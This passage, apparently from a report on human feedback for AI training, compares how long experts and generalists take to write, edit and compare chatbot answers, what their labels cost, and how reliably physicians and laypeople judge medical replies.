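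The participants didn't realise this was happening. All of them said the highlights made it easier to find the remaining terms. Those who had done better in the first experiment were no less likely to accept mistakes, and warning flags on doubtful labels made no difference. A developer therefore can't solve the problem just by hiring the most accurate experts. Levy and colleagues suggest letting one person annotate without help, then having a second person add anything the software found.

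Missing terms are the hardest faults for a checker to notice, and omissions in written replies are hard to notice for the same reasons. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch because a reviewer has to recognise something that isn't there. A physician who reads draft A may delete the advice to take ibuprofen but forget to suggest paracetamol. She would be less likely to forget if she listed what a good reply must cover before reading the draft.

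### How people correct a good robot and a bad one

People's willingness to correct a system also depends on how good they think it is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Participants could take hold of the arm at any time and guide it to the right hole. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but the researchers had fixed its movements in advance. The robot headed for the right hole in 75% of 64 attempts for half of the participants, and in 25% for the other half.

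People trusted the bad robot too much and the good robot too little, the opposite of what the researchers expected. People supervising the bad robot failed to correct 11.3% of its mistakes, compared with 2.8% for the good robot. People supervising the good robot unnecessarily corrected 9.8% of the movements that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the bad one, and they stepped in sooner, except when the robot's movements were designed to disguise where it was going.

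The researchers suspect that people hold a good robot to a high standard and are more lenient with a bad one. The bad robot also gave people more to correct, with 48 mistakes to the good one's 16, so fatigue could have played a part. The evidence against fatigue is that people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

Anyone who had read the instructions could see which hole was right, so these failures to act had little to do with skill. A system that treats every uncorrected movement as approved will still learn some of the bad robot's mistakes as good behaviour. The needless corrections of the good robot resemble the over-editing of acceptable translations. With text, a good reputation may have a worse effect, because an annotator who can't check the facts may believe a fluent chatbot.

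### Giving the steps to different people

If the steps of a correction take different skills, a developer can assign them to different people. NVIDIA did this for the dataset that accompanies the comparison data described in the previous section (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3*). Three to five annotators read each chatbot reply and wrote 2 to 10 sentences on how helpful it was and why. The researchers again kept the three opinions that agreed most, and a separate pool of annotators used them to edit the reply.

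Correcting takes less skill than demonstrating only when the draft is worth keeping. Editors received only middling replies, because a reply that most reviewers called perfectly helpful had nothing to improve, and one that most called not helpful would have needed a complete rewrite.

At first, many editors ignored the notes and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The researchers sampled these disagreements and found that the reviewers had been right much more often than the editors. They blame incentives. An editor who admits that a reply has a serious problem then has to fix it, while a reviewer can point out the same problem without extra work. The lengths of the edited replies fit this explanation, since deleting is quicker than writing. Edits that ignored the notes shortened the replies by 122 characters on average, and edits that followed them lengthened the replies by 33.

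However, the editors may not have been worse judges. The researchers do not report how many cases they checked, and the comparison was uneven because it set one editor's opinion against notes from three people whose views had already been filtered for agreement. But the incentive would apply to experts too, since a physician who gets a flat fee for each corrected reply has a reason not to notice that draft A needs a new paragraph.

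The notes also seem to have helped the models trained on this data. Wang and colleagues trained one model to edit replies using notes from a second model, and another to edit without notes. On a benchmark of hard questions, a chatbot's replies scored 85.0 unedited, 84.5 when edited without notes and 86.4 when edited with them, though these differences are about the size of the margins of error. On easy questions the model without notes did better, which makes sense if anyone can see what an answer to an easy question lacks.

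Editing data can also teach a model to copy, because human editors keep most of each reply. After imitation alone, the model returned about 30% of replies unchanged, even when the notes described clear problems. The researchers then trained it on comparisons in which a good edit beat both an unchanged reply and an edit that ignored the notes, and it stopped copying.

For draft A, a developer could ask the pharmacologist for a one-line note and give it to the generalist. With the invented figures at the start of this section, the pharmacologist notices and locates the fault 90% of the time, and the generalist repairs it well in 90% of those cases. If the generalist follows the note, together they fix the fault 81% of the time, compared with 54% for the pharmacologist alone and 24% for the generalist alone.

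## How long does each kind of label take, and what does an expert's time cost?

In the previous section's invented example, a generalist working from a pharmacologist's note fixed draft A more often than either of them did alone. Whether the note is worth buying depends on how long each person takes and how much each is paid.

### The cost of a usable label

The price a developer cares about is

cost per usable label = t × w / s

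where t is the time a label takes, w is the annotator's hourly pay and s is the share of labels that survive quality checks. Someone who takes three minutes at $20 an hour costs $1 a label, or $1.25 if the developer throws away one label in five. If three people vote on each comparison, t has to include all three people's time. The checks cost money too, so a fuller version adds their cost per label, c, and becomes (t × w + c) / s.

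Adding the cost of checking, c, can change which annotator costs least. Suppose the pharmacologist earns $90 an hour and the generalist $15. Each takes five minutes to correct draft A, and the pharmacologist takes two minutes to write a note. A second pharmacologist spends two minutes, which costs $3, checking each corrected reply.

| Who corrects draft A | One attempt | Share fixed | Cost per good reply, no check | Cost per good reply, with check |
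|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist alone | $1.25 | 24% | $5.21 | $17.71 |
| Pharmacologist alone | $7.50 | 54% | $13.89 | $19.44 |
| Pharmacologist's note, then generalist | $4.25 | 81% | $5.25 | $8.95 |

Using a generalist alone looks cheapest only if the cost of picking out the good replies is left out. About one in four is good, so the developer pays for about four expert checks for each reply she can keep.

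If the check behind s only tests whether annotators agree, errors they share will pass it, and each correct label will cost more than the formula suggests.

### How long professionals take

OpenAI has published times for work much longer than a chatbot's reply. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, software developers and film editors. The professionals needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They based each task on work they had done, and included a request, a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet, and often some reference files. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation ranked the human product and AI models' products without knowing which was which.

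A demonstration took a professional 404 minutes on average and a comparison took 109. At each occupation's median wage, a demonstration cost $361 and a comparison cost $86. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

The review times are more trustworthy than the production times, because software logged the reviews, while the professionals reported their own production times, which others in their field then checked. A separate summary in the same paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the 220 tasks instead of 6.7, with a median of 5 hours and a range from half an hour to 100 hours. In *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a different group of experts did the same 220 tasks without AI in a median of 2.34 hours. Zeinali and colleagues mostly describe their times as recorded but call them estimates in one passage.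 The cost of a professional demonstration could therefore easily be off by a factor of two.

The review time may be longer than a developer would need for each comparison, because Patwardhan and colleagues counted only the first time each reviewer graded a task, when she still had to read the request and open the files. If she then compared five more pairs for the same request, she would probably spend less time on each.

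Two professionals grading the same pair agreed 71% of the time. If their errors are independent and we ignore ties, each is right about 82% of the time. A majority vote of three would be right about 92% of the time but cost $258. Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, which more votes won't settle.

### What a demonstration that beats the model costs

As models improve, fewer demonstrations are worth training on. In 2025, the professionals' products beat the best model's in 52% of comparisons. A developer who wanted only the winning products would pay $361 for each product and $86 for a comparison to see whether it won, then discard nearly half. That comes to about $850 per demonstration kept.

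By 2026 the share had probably fallen. Zeinali and colleagues ran several models with publicly available weights on the 220 tasks. In their results by occupation, the best model, GLM 5.2, matched or beat the unaided expert on 128 tasks, or 58%. The judge was a small language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 sampled comparisons, so the 58% isn't directly comparable with the 47.6%. If the 58% is roughly right, and times and wages have not changed, a demonstration that beats the model costs about $1,070. The price would presumably be higher for a demonstration that beats the strongest closed models of late 2026.

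Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did best on tasks that took professionals less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. So the demonstrations still worth buying are probably the slow, expensive ones.

### How review time limits the savings

A developer could also have the model write a draft and pay the professional only to review it and repair it where needed. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported OpenAI's finding that models did the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than people. That figure counts only the time the model spends working. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how long the job takes if a professional reviews one draft and redoes the work from scratch whenever the draft isn't good enough:

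expected time = M + R + (1 − a) × H

M is the model's working time (about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5), R is the review time (109 minutes), H is the time for unaided work (404 minutes), and a is the share of drafts the professional accepts. GPT-5's drafts beat the professional's work 39% of the time, and the other rows in the table show the results for other values of a.

| Drafts accepted | Expected minutes | Speed compared with working unaided |
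|---|---|---|
| 0% | 518 | 0.78× |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 | 1.12× |
| 60% | 275 | 1.47× |
| 90% | 154 | 2.63× |
| 100% | 114 | 3.56× |

The procedure saves time only if the professional accepts more than about 28% of drafts. With GPT-4o, whose drafts won 12.5% of the time, it was slower than working unaided. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that even a perfect model would make the procedure at most 3.56 times as fast as working unaided, or about 3.7 times if the model took no time. Any further speedup would have to come from faster reviewing.

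Lijo also questions the assumption that a rejected draft must be redone from scratch, since a report with one wrong figure may need only a new figure. If the repair takes anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, the speedup for GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 3.56, so correcting a draft would take between 28% and 89% as long as producing the work. The lower half of that range seems plausible for many drafts. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals review GPT-5's losing products, the most common verdict was that they were usable but weaker than the human's. Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic".

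Review time falls only slowly as drafts improve. Lijo models a reviewer searching for an error that may not be there, who is less likely to have missed it the longer she looks. If an error takes five minutes to find on average and she decides sensibly when to stop, a tenfold drop in the error rate saves her about 12 minutes, whether it falls from 50% to 5% or from 10% to 1%. In one of Lijo's examples, where a missed error wastes ten hours and a caught one ten minutes, reviewing stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To establish that a model is that reliable, a developer would need an expert to check about 350 drafts in a row and find no errors.

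The model is simplified, and Lijo tested it only on an AI reviewer, which tended to check either everything or nothing. When the reviewer was told that 3% of drafts contained an error but the true rate was 30%, it checked far less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. It let none through when given the true rate. People who trust a good chatbot may behave similarly, so a fast review may mean that the reviewer skipped the checking.

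### Professionals working with AI

Zeinali and colleagues provide the closest measurement of how long a correction takes in practice. They had experts do the same 220 tasks alone and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in an ordinary chat window. The recorded time for work with a model covered setting up the task, writing prompts, waiting for the model, reviewing its output and fixing it. This is broader than a correction, because the experts also decided what to ask for, but it includes everything a correction involves.

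The experts with AI took about 23% less time on average, a smaller saving than the hundredfold figure might suggest. The estimate is also uncertain. Zeinali and colleagues give a margin of error for the tasks where GLM 5.2 working alone had matched the assisted expert. The saving on those tasks was also 23%, with a 95% interval from 5% more time to 46% less. Different people worked in the two conditions, so some of the difference may come from who they were. Lijo also cites a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them.

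The assisted experts' work also appeared to be better. GLM 5.2 matched or beat it about half as often as it did the unaided experts' work. But a language model made those judgements, and it may favour work that another language model helped to write. If the improvement is real, a developer who buys assisted work gets better training data for less money, and the gain is larger than the 23%.

### Short comparisons

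Most feedback for chatbots involves much smaller items. For *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 16 university graduates compared pairs of chatbot answers to everyday requests, such as writing a poem or summarising a passage. They took about 180 seconds per pair, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds, and earned $16 an hour, so each comparison cost about 80 cents. Four people judged each of 1,752 pairs, which comes to about 350 hours and $5,600. On average, an annotator made the same choice as the majority of the other three 67% of the time. Agreement was higher on questions with checkable answers, such as reasoning over numbers (74%), than on open questions (60%).

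Physicians have made comparisons much faster. In *MedSonor* (Yu, Chen and Wang, 2026), six physicians compared chatbot replies to requests that included a medical recording, such as a cough or heart sounds. Each made 120 comparisons in about an hour and a half, or about 45 seconds each, including any time spent listening. That left little time to look anything up. Each physician received 1,000 yuan, or about $95 an hour and $1.19 a comparison at seven yuan to the dollar.

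The physicians earned about six times as much per hour as the graduates, but their comparisons cost only 50% more. This doesn't mean that physicians judge four times as fast, because the two groups compared different items. The physicians also apparently received a fixed sum for the whole job, which may have encouraged them to work faster.

The cost of a usable label in that study depends heavily on what counts as usable. The physicians declined to judge only 12 of 720 comparisons, so if every judgement counts, the cost stays close to $1.19. But on the 18 pairs that all six physicians judged, two physicians agreed only 59.6% of the time, and all six agreed on only four pairs. A developer who kept only unanimous pairs would pay for six judgements per pair and keep two pairs in nine, at about $32 per usable comparison.

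Other short judgements take similar amounts of time. In *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025), annotators took a median of 82 seconds to read a very short story and some machine-written feedback on it, answer several questions about the feedback and write a short comment. In the translation study in the previous section, marking a sentence took only about 10 seconds and correcting it about 50.

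### Why comparisons are sometimes barely cheaper than demonstrations

In GDPval, a demonstration took 3.7 times as long as a comparison, but that ratio changes with the length of the output and with how hard its claims are to check. Suppose an annotator needs a minute to understand a question, writes 20 words a minute and reads 200 words a minute.

| Reply | Time to write one | Time to compare two | Ratio |
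|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words, nothing to check | 2.5 min | 1.3 min | 1.9 |
| 300 words, nothing to check | 16 min | 4 min | 4.0 |
| 300 words, 10 minutes of checking for both jobs | 26 min | 14 min | 1.9 |
| 300 words, 10 minutes of checking only when comparing | 16 min | 14 min | 1.1 |

For very short replies, most of the time goes into understanding the question, which is necessary for both writing a reply and comparing replies. For longer replies, the ratio of writing time to comparing time rises towards five, because people read faster than they write. The ratio falls again when there are facts to check.

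The last row is realistic when the annotator is an expert. A pharmacist who writes her own reply to the patient on lisinopril can stick to what she knows. If she compares two replies she didn't write, she may have to look up an interaction she has never heard of, or a made-up study cited in one of them. She can save time by checking only the claims on which the replies differ, but two replies written separately may differ on nearly everything.

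The ratio can also be much higher than five. A professional probably spends much of the 404 minutes working out what to write, and a reviewer doesn't have to repeat all of that. The gap is widest when the work is hard to do but easy to check, like factorising an equation.

### Are experts faster than novices?

An expert could plausibly label faster or slower than a novice. She recognises familiar problems at once and doesn't need to look up what a drug does, but she also notices more possible errors and may stop to consider a dose that a novice would overlook. A novice who judges answers by their length and tone can be very quick, but in that case the speed is a sign of bad labels.

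Only one of the studies described so far directly compares how long experienced and inexperienced people take. It covers demonstrations by robot operators, and the inexperienced pair took nearly twice as long on one of the tasks. The studies in this section that asked people to compare responses don't show whether experts are faster at judging text. All of GDPval's graders were professionals, and the annotators in *HREF* were all generalists. Yu and colleagues had two senior physicians and four in training, but reported one overall time for all six. The two seniors did not agree with each other more often than the trainees did (53% against 60%), though two people judging 18 pairs is too little to conclude much from.

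A developer can still work out how much faster an expert would have to be to justify her higher pay. At $95 an hour, a physician costs about six times as much as a generalist at $16. If 80% of her labels are usable and 40% of the generalist's are, she has to work three times as fast to match the generalist's cost per usable label. In the earlier example, generalists chose correctly only 15% of the time on pairs that depend on a fact most laypeople don't know. On those pairs, a physician who is right 80% of the time nearly matches the generalist's cost per correct label even at the same speed, and the developer doesn't have to pay someone to find the few good labels among the generalist's bad ones.

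Timing both groups on the same pairs would answer the question. A hundred pairs at three minutes each takes a person five hours, so five generalists and five physicians would cost less than $3,000 at these rates. The developer should have the right answers for some of the pairs, to check whether the faster people made more mistakes.

### What specialists earn and why they are scarce

The graduates' $16 an hour and the physicians' $95 give some idea of the range of annotation pay. Ordinary wages are another guide, because a specialist has little reason to label data for less than her usual job pays. GDPval's production costs work out to an average of about $54 an hour, and the figures from Zeinali and colleagues imply median US wages of about $72 for lawyers and $64 for software developers. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that such figures probably understate what their experts would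 charge, because the experts were much more experienced than the median worker. Someone with a full-time job may also want more for working in the evenings.

Even large professions have few suitable annotators. The United States has about 750,000 lawyers and 1.65 million software developers, according to Zeinali and colleagues, but an AI developer usually needs people who have a particular specialty and time to spare. The developer then has to screen them. The GDPval team required a record of promotion and professional recognition, a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Even for general comparisons, Lyu and colleagues considered only people with a degree and an approval rating above 99% on a crowdwork site, tested 50 of them on ten easy pairs, and hired 16.

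Screening adds little to the cost of each label when each annotator goes on to do a lot of work. If Lyu and colleagues' 50 candidates spent three minutes on each test pair at $16 an hour, the test cost $400, or 6 cents for each of the 7,008 labels that followed. Specialists cost much more to screen and train. For a physician paid $95 an hour, one hour of interviews and training adds 79 cents to the $1.19 cost of each comparison if the physician does 120 of them, but only about 5 cents if the physician does 2,000. A developer with steady work for a few specialists therefore pays much less per label than one who recruits a new group for every project.

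## What does the evidence from medicine show?

Physicians cost several times as much per hour as generalists, so a developer training a medical chatbot needs to know what it gains by hiring them. Several research teams have collected clinicians' judgements of chatbots' answers, and two of those teams also collected judgements from people without medical training.

### Laypeople and physicians on the same answers

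In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The physicians rated medical qualities such as accuracy. The laypeople rated whether an answer gave clear steps to take, how easy it was to understand and how trustworthy it seemed.

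| Average rating | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT's answers. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and hardly distinguished them on trust, where ChatGPT scored 3.98 and Claude 3.91, although the physicians saw a gap of nearly a full point in completeness. On the other two qualities, the laypeople ranked the models in the same order as the physicians for clear steps and in the opposite order for ease of understanding. Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion that the laypeople hardly told the models apart is therefore true only of trust.

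Whether laypeople's comparisons are usable therefore depends on the question they are asked. Their choices will tend to favour the model physicians rate highest if a developer asks which answer gives clearer steps, but the model physicians rate lowest if she asks which is easier to follow. Among ChatGPT's own answers, laypeople also found the ones that physicians rated more accurate and complete harder to understand. If the developer asks an open question such as "Which do you prefer?", she doesn't control how much weight laypeople give to clear steps and how much to ease of following.

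The two panels had almost the same ICC, 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the laypeople. But these figures are for the average rating of a whole panel, and the lay panel was twice as large. The ICC for a single rater is about 0.16 for a physician and 0.09 for a layperson. At the hourly rates in the previous section, ten laypeople would still cost only a third as much as five physicians. Their ratings would reliably measure how clear and believable an answer is, which is not what the developer would hire physicians to judge.

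The study can't show how often laypeople would pick the worse of two answers, because they weren't asked to choose between answers or rate accuracy. Physicians flagged invented facts in less than 1% of their ratings of any model, so the study also contained few bad answers. Laypeople might still reject a dangerous answer even if they can't rank three decent ones.

*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they would not. Four models answered 50 questions that real patients had sent to an online consultation service, first with a plain instruction and then with an instruction to show more empathy. Medical experts and patients scored the answers out of 5. With the empathetic instruction, the experts' accuracy score for Claude fell from 5.0 to 1.5, while patients' trust rose slightly, from 4.65 to 4.75. Two other models, Mixtral and Med-PaLM,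 also scored a point lower on accuracy and slightly higher on trust. One would expect the same pattern from people choosing between the friendly draft A and the stiffer draft B.

The expert scores are weak evidence, however. Their standard deviations are consistent with a panel of only two people. The tables label the scores as human, but another passage calls the expert assessment "simulated". A larger study with named specialists could easily find a smaller drop in accuracy. Still, the patients' scores barely changed, regardless of the experts' ratings.

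### Do clinicians choose the safer answer?

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preferred, Not Safer* that if laypeople miss medical faults, having clinicians compare the answers instead isn't enough. They analysed 26,804 comparisons from MOOVE, a platform where more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries compared answers from 13 models without knowing which model wrote which. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores for clinically important problems. Because the same clinician chose and scored the answers, the researchers could check each choice against that clinician's own view of safety without settling which clinicians were right.

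They did this for 5,168 comparisons with complete data, using two measures. The contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one. The non-informativeness rate is the share in which the chosen answer scored lower than or the same as the rejected one. The difference between the two rates is the share of ties, and the table shows all three outcomes.

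| Criterion | Chosen answer scored lower | Tie | Chosen answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 39% to 46% of choices, clinicians did not rate the chosen answer as safer than the other. Most of these were ties, though, so clinicians had to choose on other grounds. When clinicians did score one answer as less harmful, they chose it about 93% of the time, and when they scored one as more accurate, they chose it about 97% of the time. They may have adjusted their scores to match their choices, which would inflate these figures, but the data give little reason to think that they often prefer an answer they consider dangerous.

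The researchers also tested which features best predicted the choices. They measured each model's fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing and approaches 1 as its predictions become perfect. A model using only scores for accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551, and one using what the researchers call surface features did slightly better, at 0.588.

But the surface features were the length of the answer and the clinicians' own scores for clarity and completeness, and completeness affects safety in medicine. A reply that leaves out the kidney warning is both incomplete and unsafe. The two groups of features also overlap heavily, since all the features together reached only 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety scores therefore improves the fit by about 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features improves it by about 0.14. Clinicians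 who like an answer probably tend to give it good marks for everything. The gap of 0.037 between the two groups is too small to show that clinicians put style before safety.

Length is a more convincing problem. Clinicians tended to choose longer answers, and among longer answers their preference for a model was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy (0.01, compared with 0.62 among shorter answers). These correlations are rough because they come from about a dozen models, but they fit a concern from research on exam marking that people are worse at comparing long texts than things they can take in at a glance.

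The comparison between models is the weakest part of the analysis because clinicians in different specialties tested different models on different cases. Some models had to interpret images of ECGs, and about 90% of the answers about ECGs failed on accuracy or harmlessness. Other models were given no images. This makes it hard to compare GPT-OSS, the model clinicians preferred most, which failed on harmlessness 18.0% of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second most preferred, which failed 7.2% of the time.

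The ECG results also show where comparisons run out. If nine in ten answers fail, then both answers in a pair fail at least 80% of the time, assuming that failures are independent. A cardiologist can say which of two wrong readings is less wrong, but the model rarely sees a correct one. It would learn more from the cardiologist's own reading. (These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may fail less often.)

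### What clinicians say they are choosing for

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) describes a similar platform where clinicians ask their own questions. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had made 1,571 choices between answers from two randomly selected models, taking a median of 55 seconds each. They gave reasons for only 153 of these choices. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy.

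Clinicians may still care about accuracy at least as much as detail, because if both answers were accurate, only detail was left to distinguish them. Their reasons also varied with the task. When they asked for help explaining something to a patient, clarity and presentation made up 60% of the reasons.

To test the influence of style, Wu and colleagues added length, headings, lists, bold text and citations to the model that ranked the chatbots. Chosen answers were longer (a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804), but length had no clear effect after adjusting for the other features. The ranking also hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the versions with and without style. This seems to conflict with the MOOVE analysis, but Wu and colleagues counted only characters and formatting marks, while Elhassan and colleagues also treated clinicians' opinions of clarity and completeness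 as surface features. Formatting probably sways clinicians a little, and much of the rest of the "surface" effect may be medical judgement.

Some of the written reasons required knowledge no generalist would have. One clinician explained that an answer had correctly identified a neurofibrillary tangle, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, under the microscope, while the other had described a structure that wasn't there. Another wrote that both answers were wrong and that one had mistaken brain tissue for liver. Clinicians can report this in MedArena with a button for preferring neither answer. If clinicians had to pick one, a reward model would receive a wrong diagnosis marked as the better answer.

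Wu and colleagues acknowledge that MedArena never checks the choices against a known right answer, so a persuasive but wrong answer could still win. MOOVE addresses this by collecting safety scores along with the choices. Where a clinician chose one answer but scored the other higher for safety or accuracy, Elhassan and colleagues reversed the choice before ranking the models. Going by the contradiction rates, this would affect at most about 6% of choices, yet several models changed places in the ranking. A developer could clean training data in the same way, but reversing a choice is risky when the safer answer was safe only because it gave almost no information.

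### Three psychiatrists who could not agree

Both platforms show what individual clinicians prefer, but not whether other clinicians would agree, and in mental health they often don't. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

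For a single rater, the ICC ranged from 0.09 for how well the chatbot made its limits clear to 0.30 for active listening. So at most about 30% of the variation in scores came from real differences between replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC to between 0.22 and 0.56, which is still low for a panel of specialists.

Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists' scores for replies about suicidal thoughts lay 0.60 points from their shared average, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The researchers highlight suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, as the area of greatest disagreement, but the psychiatrists disagreed very slightly more about replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The differences between topics are also small compared with the differences between psychiatrists. On how clearly the chatbot stated its limits, the strictest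 psychiatrist's average was 1.69 points below the most lenient one's.

The interviews explain that gap. The strictest psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of replies a 2. The most lenient accepted replies that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The psychiatrists also had different priorities. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply could make the person close the chat and not try again. The third thought most about the user's culture and circumstances.

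These results make it risky to rely on one physician per answer, as is common, although mental health may be an unusually hard field to agree on. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) divided 212 answers to everyday health questions among nine physicians, with one judging each answer, and reported that about 76% were accurate. No answer got a second rating, so readers can't tell how much the 76% depends on which physician judged which answer.

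### Experts who disagree on the diagnosis but agree on the order

Jafari and colleagues tested only ratings. A strict rater and a lenient one can give different scores but still put two replies in the same order, so comparisons would remove that kind of disagreement. The best test of how much this matters comes from retinopathy of prematurity, a disease in which blood vessels in the retinas of premature babies grow abnormally and can cause blindness.

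Doctors decide whether to treat retinopathy of prematurity partly by looking for "plus disease", in which the vessels at the back of the eye are abnormally wide and twisted. The vessels vary along a continuous spectrum, so each doctor has to decide where normal ends and disease begins. According to *SmartPlus*, which presents software for scoring the vessels, experts disagree mainly because they set this cut-off in different places. For example, in *An international comparison of retinopathy of prematurity grading performance*, readers in the United Kingdom found plus disease in an average of 14.1 of 42 eye examinations, while readers in Australia and New Zealand found it in 8.5 of the same 42. The British readers would also have treated about 50% more eyes. *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* still mentions disagreement among experts along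 the spectrum.

Six experts agreed poorly when they classified images of eyes as plus, pre-plus or normal. The weighted kappa between two experts averaged 0.27 and ranged from 0.06 to 0.63. The experts then compared pairs of images, and the Elo formula, which is also used to rank chess players, converted each expert's choices into a ranking by severity. On a set of 34 images, the rankings from any two experts correlated at 0.84 on average and never below 0.74. The experts largely agreed on which eyes were worse but used different cutoffs between the categories.

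Part of the jump from 0.27 to 0.84 comes from the change of statistic, though, because differences in strictness between raters lower kappa but not a correlation. When members of the committee that maintains the disease's international classification graded images on a scale from 1 to 9, their grades gave an average kappa of 0.67 and a correlation of 0.88. They did this without comparing pairs, so a scale with more steps can preserve the order about as well as comparisons do. A developer who already has ratings may be able to recover some of this agreement with little extra work by using only the order in which each rater placed the answers.

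### Would comparisons have helped the psychiatrists?

Comparisons would have helped only in part, because they would have replaced the disagreement with many ties. The strictest psychiatrist gave nearly every reply the same score on the chatbot's limits. If 92% of replies get a 2, about 85% of random pairs are two 2s, and the psychiatrist would have to call those pairs equal or choose on some other quality.

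Comparisons also can't remove disagreement about what matters. The severity of plus disease varies along one scale, from normal vessels to very abnormal ones, but a reply to someone who hints at suicide can be cautious, warm, brief or thorough, and improving one of these qualities may weaken another. Suppose one reply gives a crisis line and little else, and the other engages with the person's feelings but says less about getting help. A psychiatrist who thinks first about harm might pick the first, and one who worries about cold replies might pick the second, though each would be judging consistently.

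The physicians in the previous section who compared replies about medical recordings often disagreed about which was better, so asking for comparisons does not seem to be enough to make physicians agree reliably.

For disagreements like these, Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before they start, and that developers store each rating with the approach behind it. The average of the three psychiatrists' scores may not reflect any approach to treatment that one of them would defend. A developer who knows that one set of labels comes from experts who give the most weight to harm can deliberately choose whether to use it for a crisis service or a general chatbot.

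### Physicians' own answers

Imitating a physician's written answer makes sense if the answer is good for the patient as well as correct. Barone and colleagues compared physicians' answers with models' answers and with the physicians' answers after models had rewritten them to be clearer and kinder. They used two sets of 50 questions, one with explanations from US National Institutes of Health websites and the other with physicians' replies to individual patients.

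On the first set, patients rated the expert-written explanations 2.5 out of 5 for trust and 2.1 for ease of understanding, and the rewritten versions 4.5 to 4.7 for trust and 4.4 to 4.6 for ease. On the second set, the physicians' replies already scored 4.6 for trust and 4.7 for ease, so there was little left to improve. The physicians' replies probably scored higher than the official explanations because a physician answering a patient can see what the patient is worried about, while an official explanation is written for no particular reader. So a developer who wants demonstrations for a patient-facing chatbot should collect replies to real patients rather than medical reference text.

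Rewriting carried some risk of inaccuracy. The experts gave the original explanations a flat 5.0 for accuracy, and the rewritten versions scored between 4.0 and 5.0 depending on the model. The 5.0 suggests that the experts may have treated the originals as the standard of correctness, in which case any departure would lower the score. Barone and colleagues also used software to measure how close each rewrite was in meaning to the original. The closest model averaged 0.92 out of 1 on the first set, but they warn that this measure doesn't catch a wrong dose or a missing drug. A rewrite of draft B could score high on that measure even if it dropped the word "not".

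Barone and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues in which judges preferred ChatGPT's replies to physicians' on a Reddit forum 79% of the time, largely for their empathy and tone. Physicians may write more briefly to strangers on a forum than to their own patients. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt any plan to train chatbots on physicians' prose as it stands. The physicians' knowledge is the part worth imitating, and a model can supply much of the wording as long as someone checks the facts afterwards.

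### Physicians as editors

In the opposite arrangement, a model writes the draft and the physician corrects it. The time saved depends on how many drafts she can use. In the trial of machine-drafted patient messages described earlier, clinicians kept more than a tenth of the draft in only about a quarter of their messages. If the drafts saved all of the writing in that quarter and none in the rest, they saved time overall only when reading a draft took less than a quarter as long as writing a reply.

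At the reading and writing speeds assumed in the previous section, a 100-word draft takes half a minute to read and a reply takes five minutes to write. The clinician would save at most 45 seconds per message on average, or 15%. Looking up one drug interaction could use up that saving. Newer models probably write better drafts, which would save more time.

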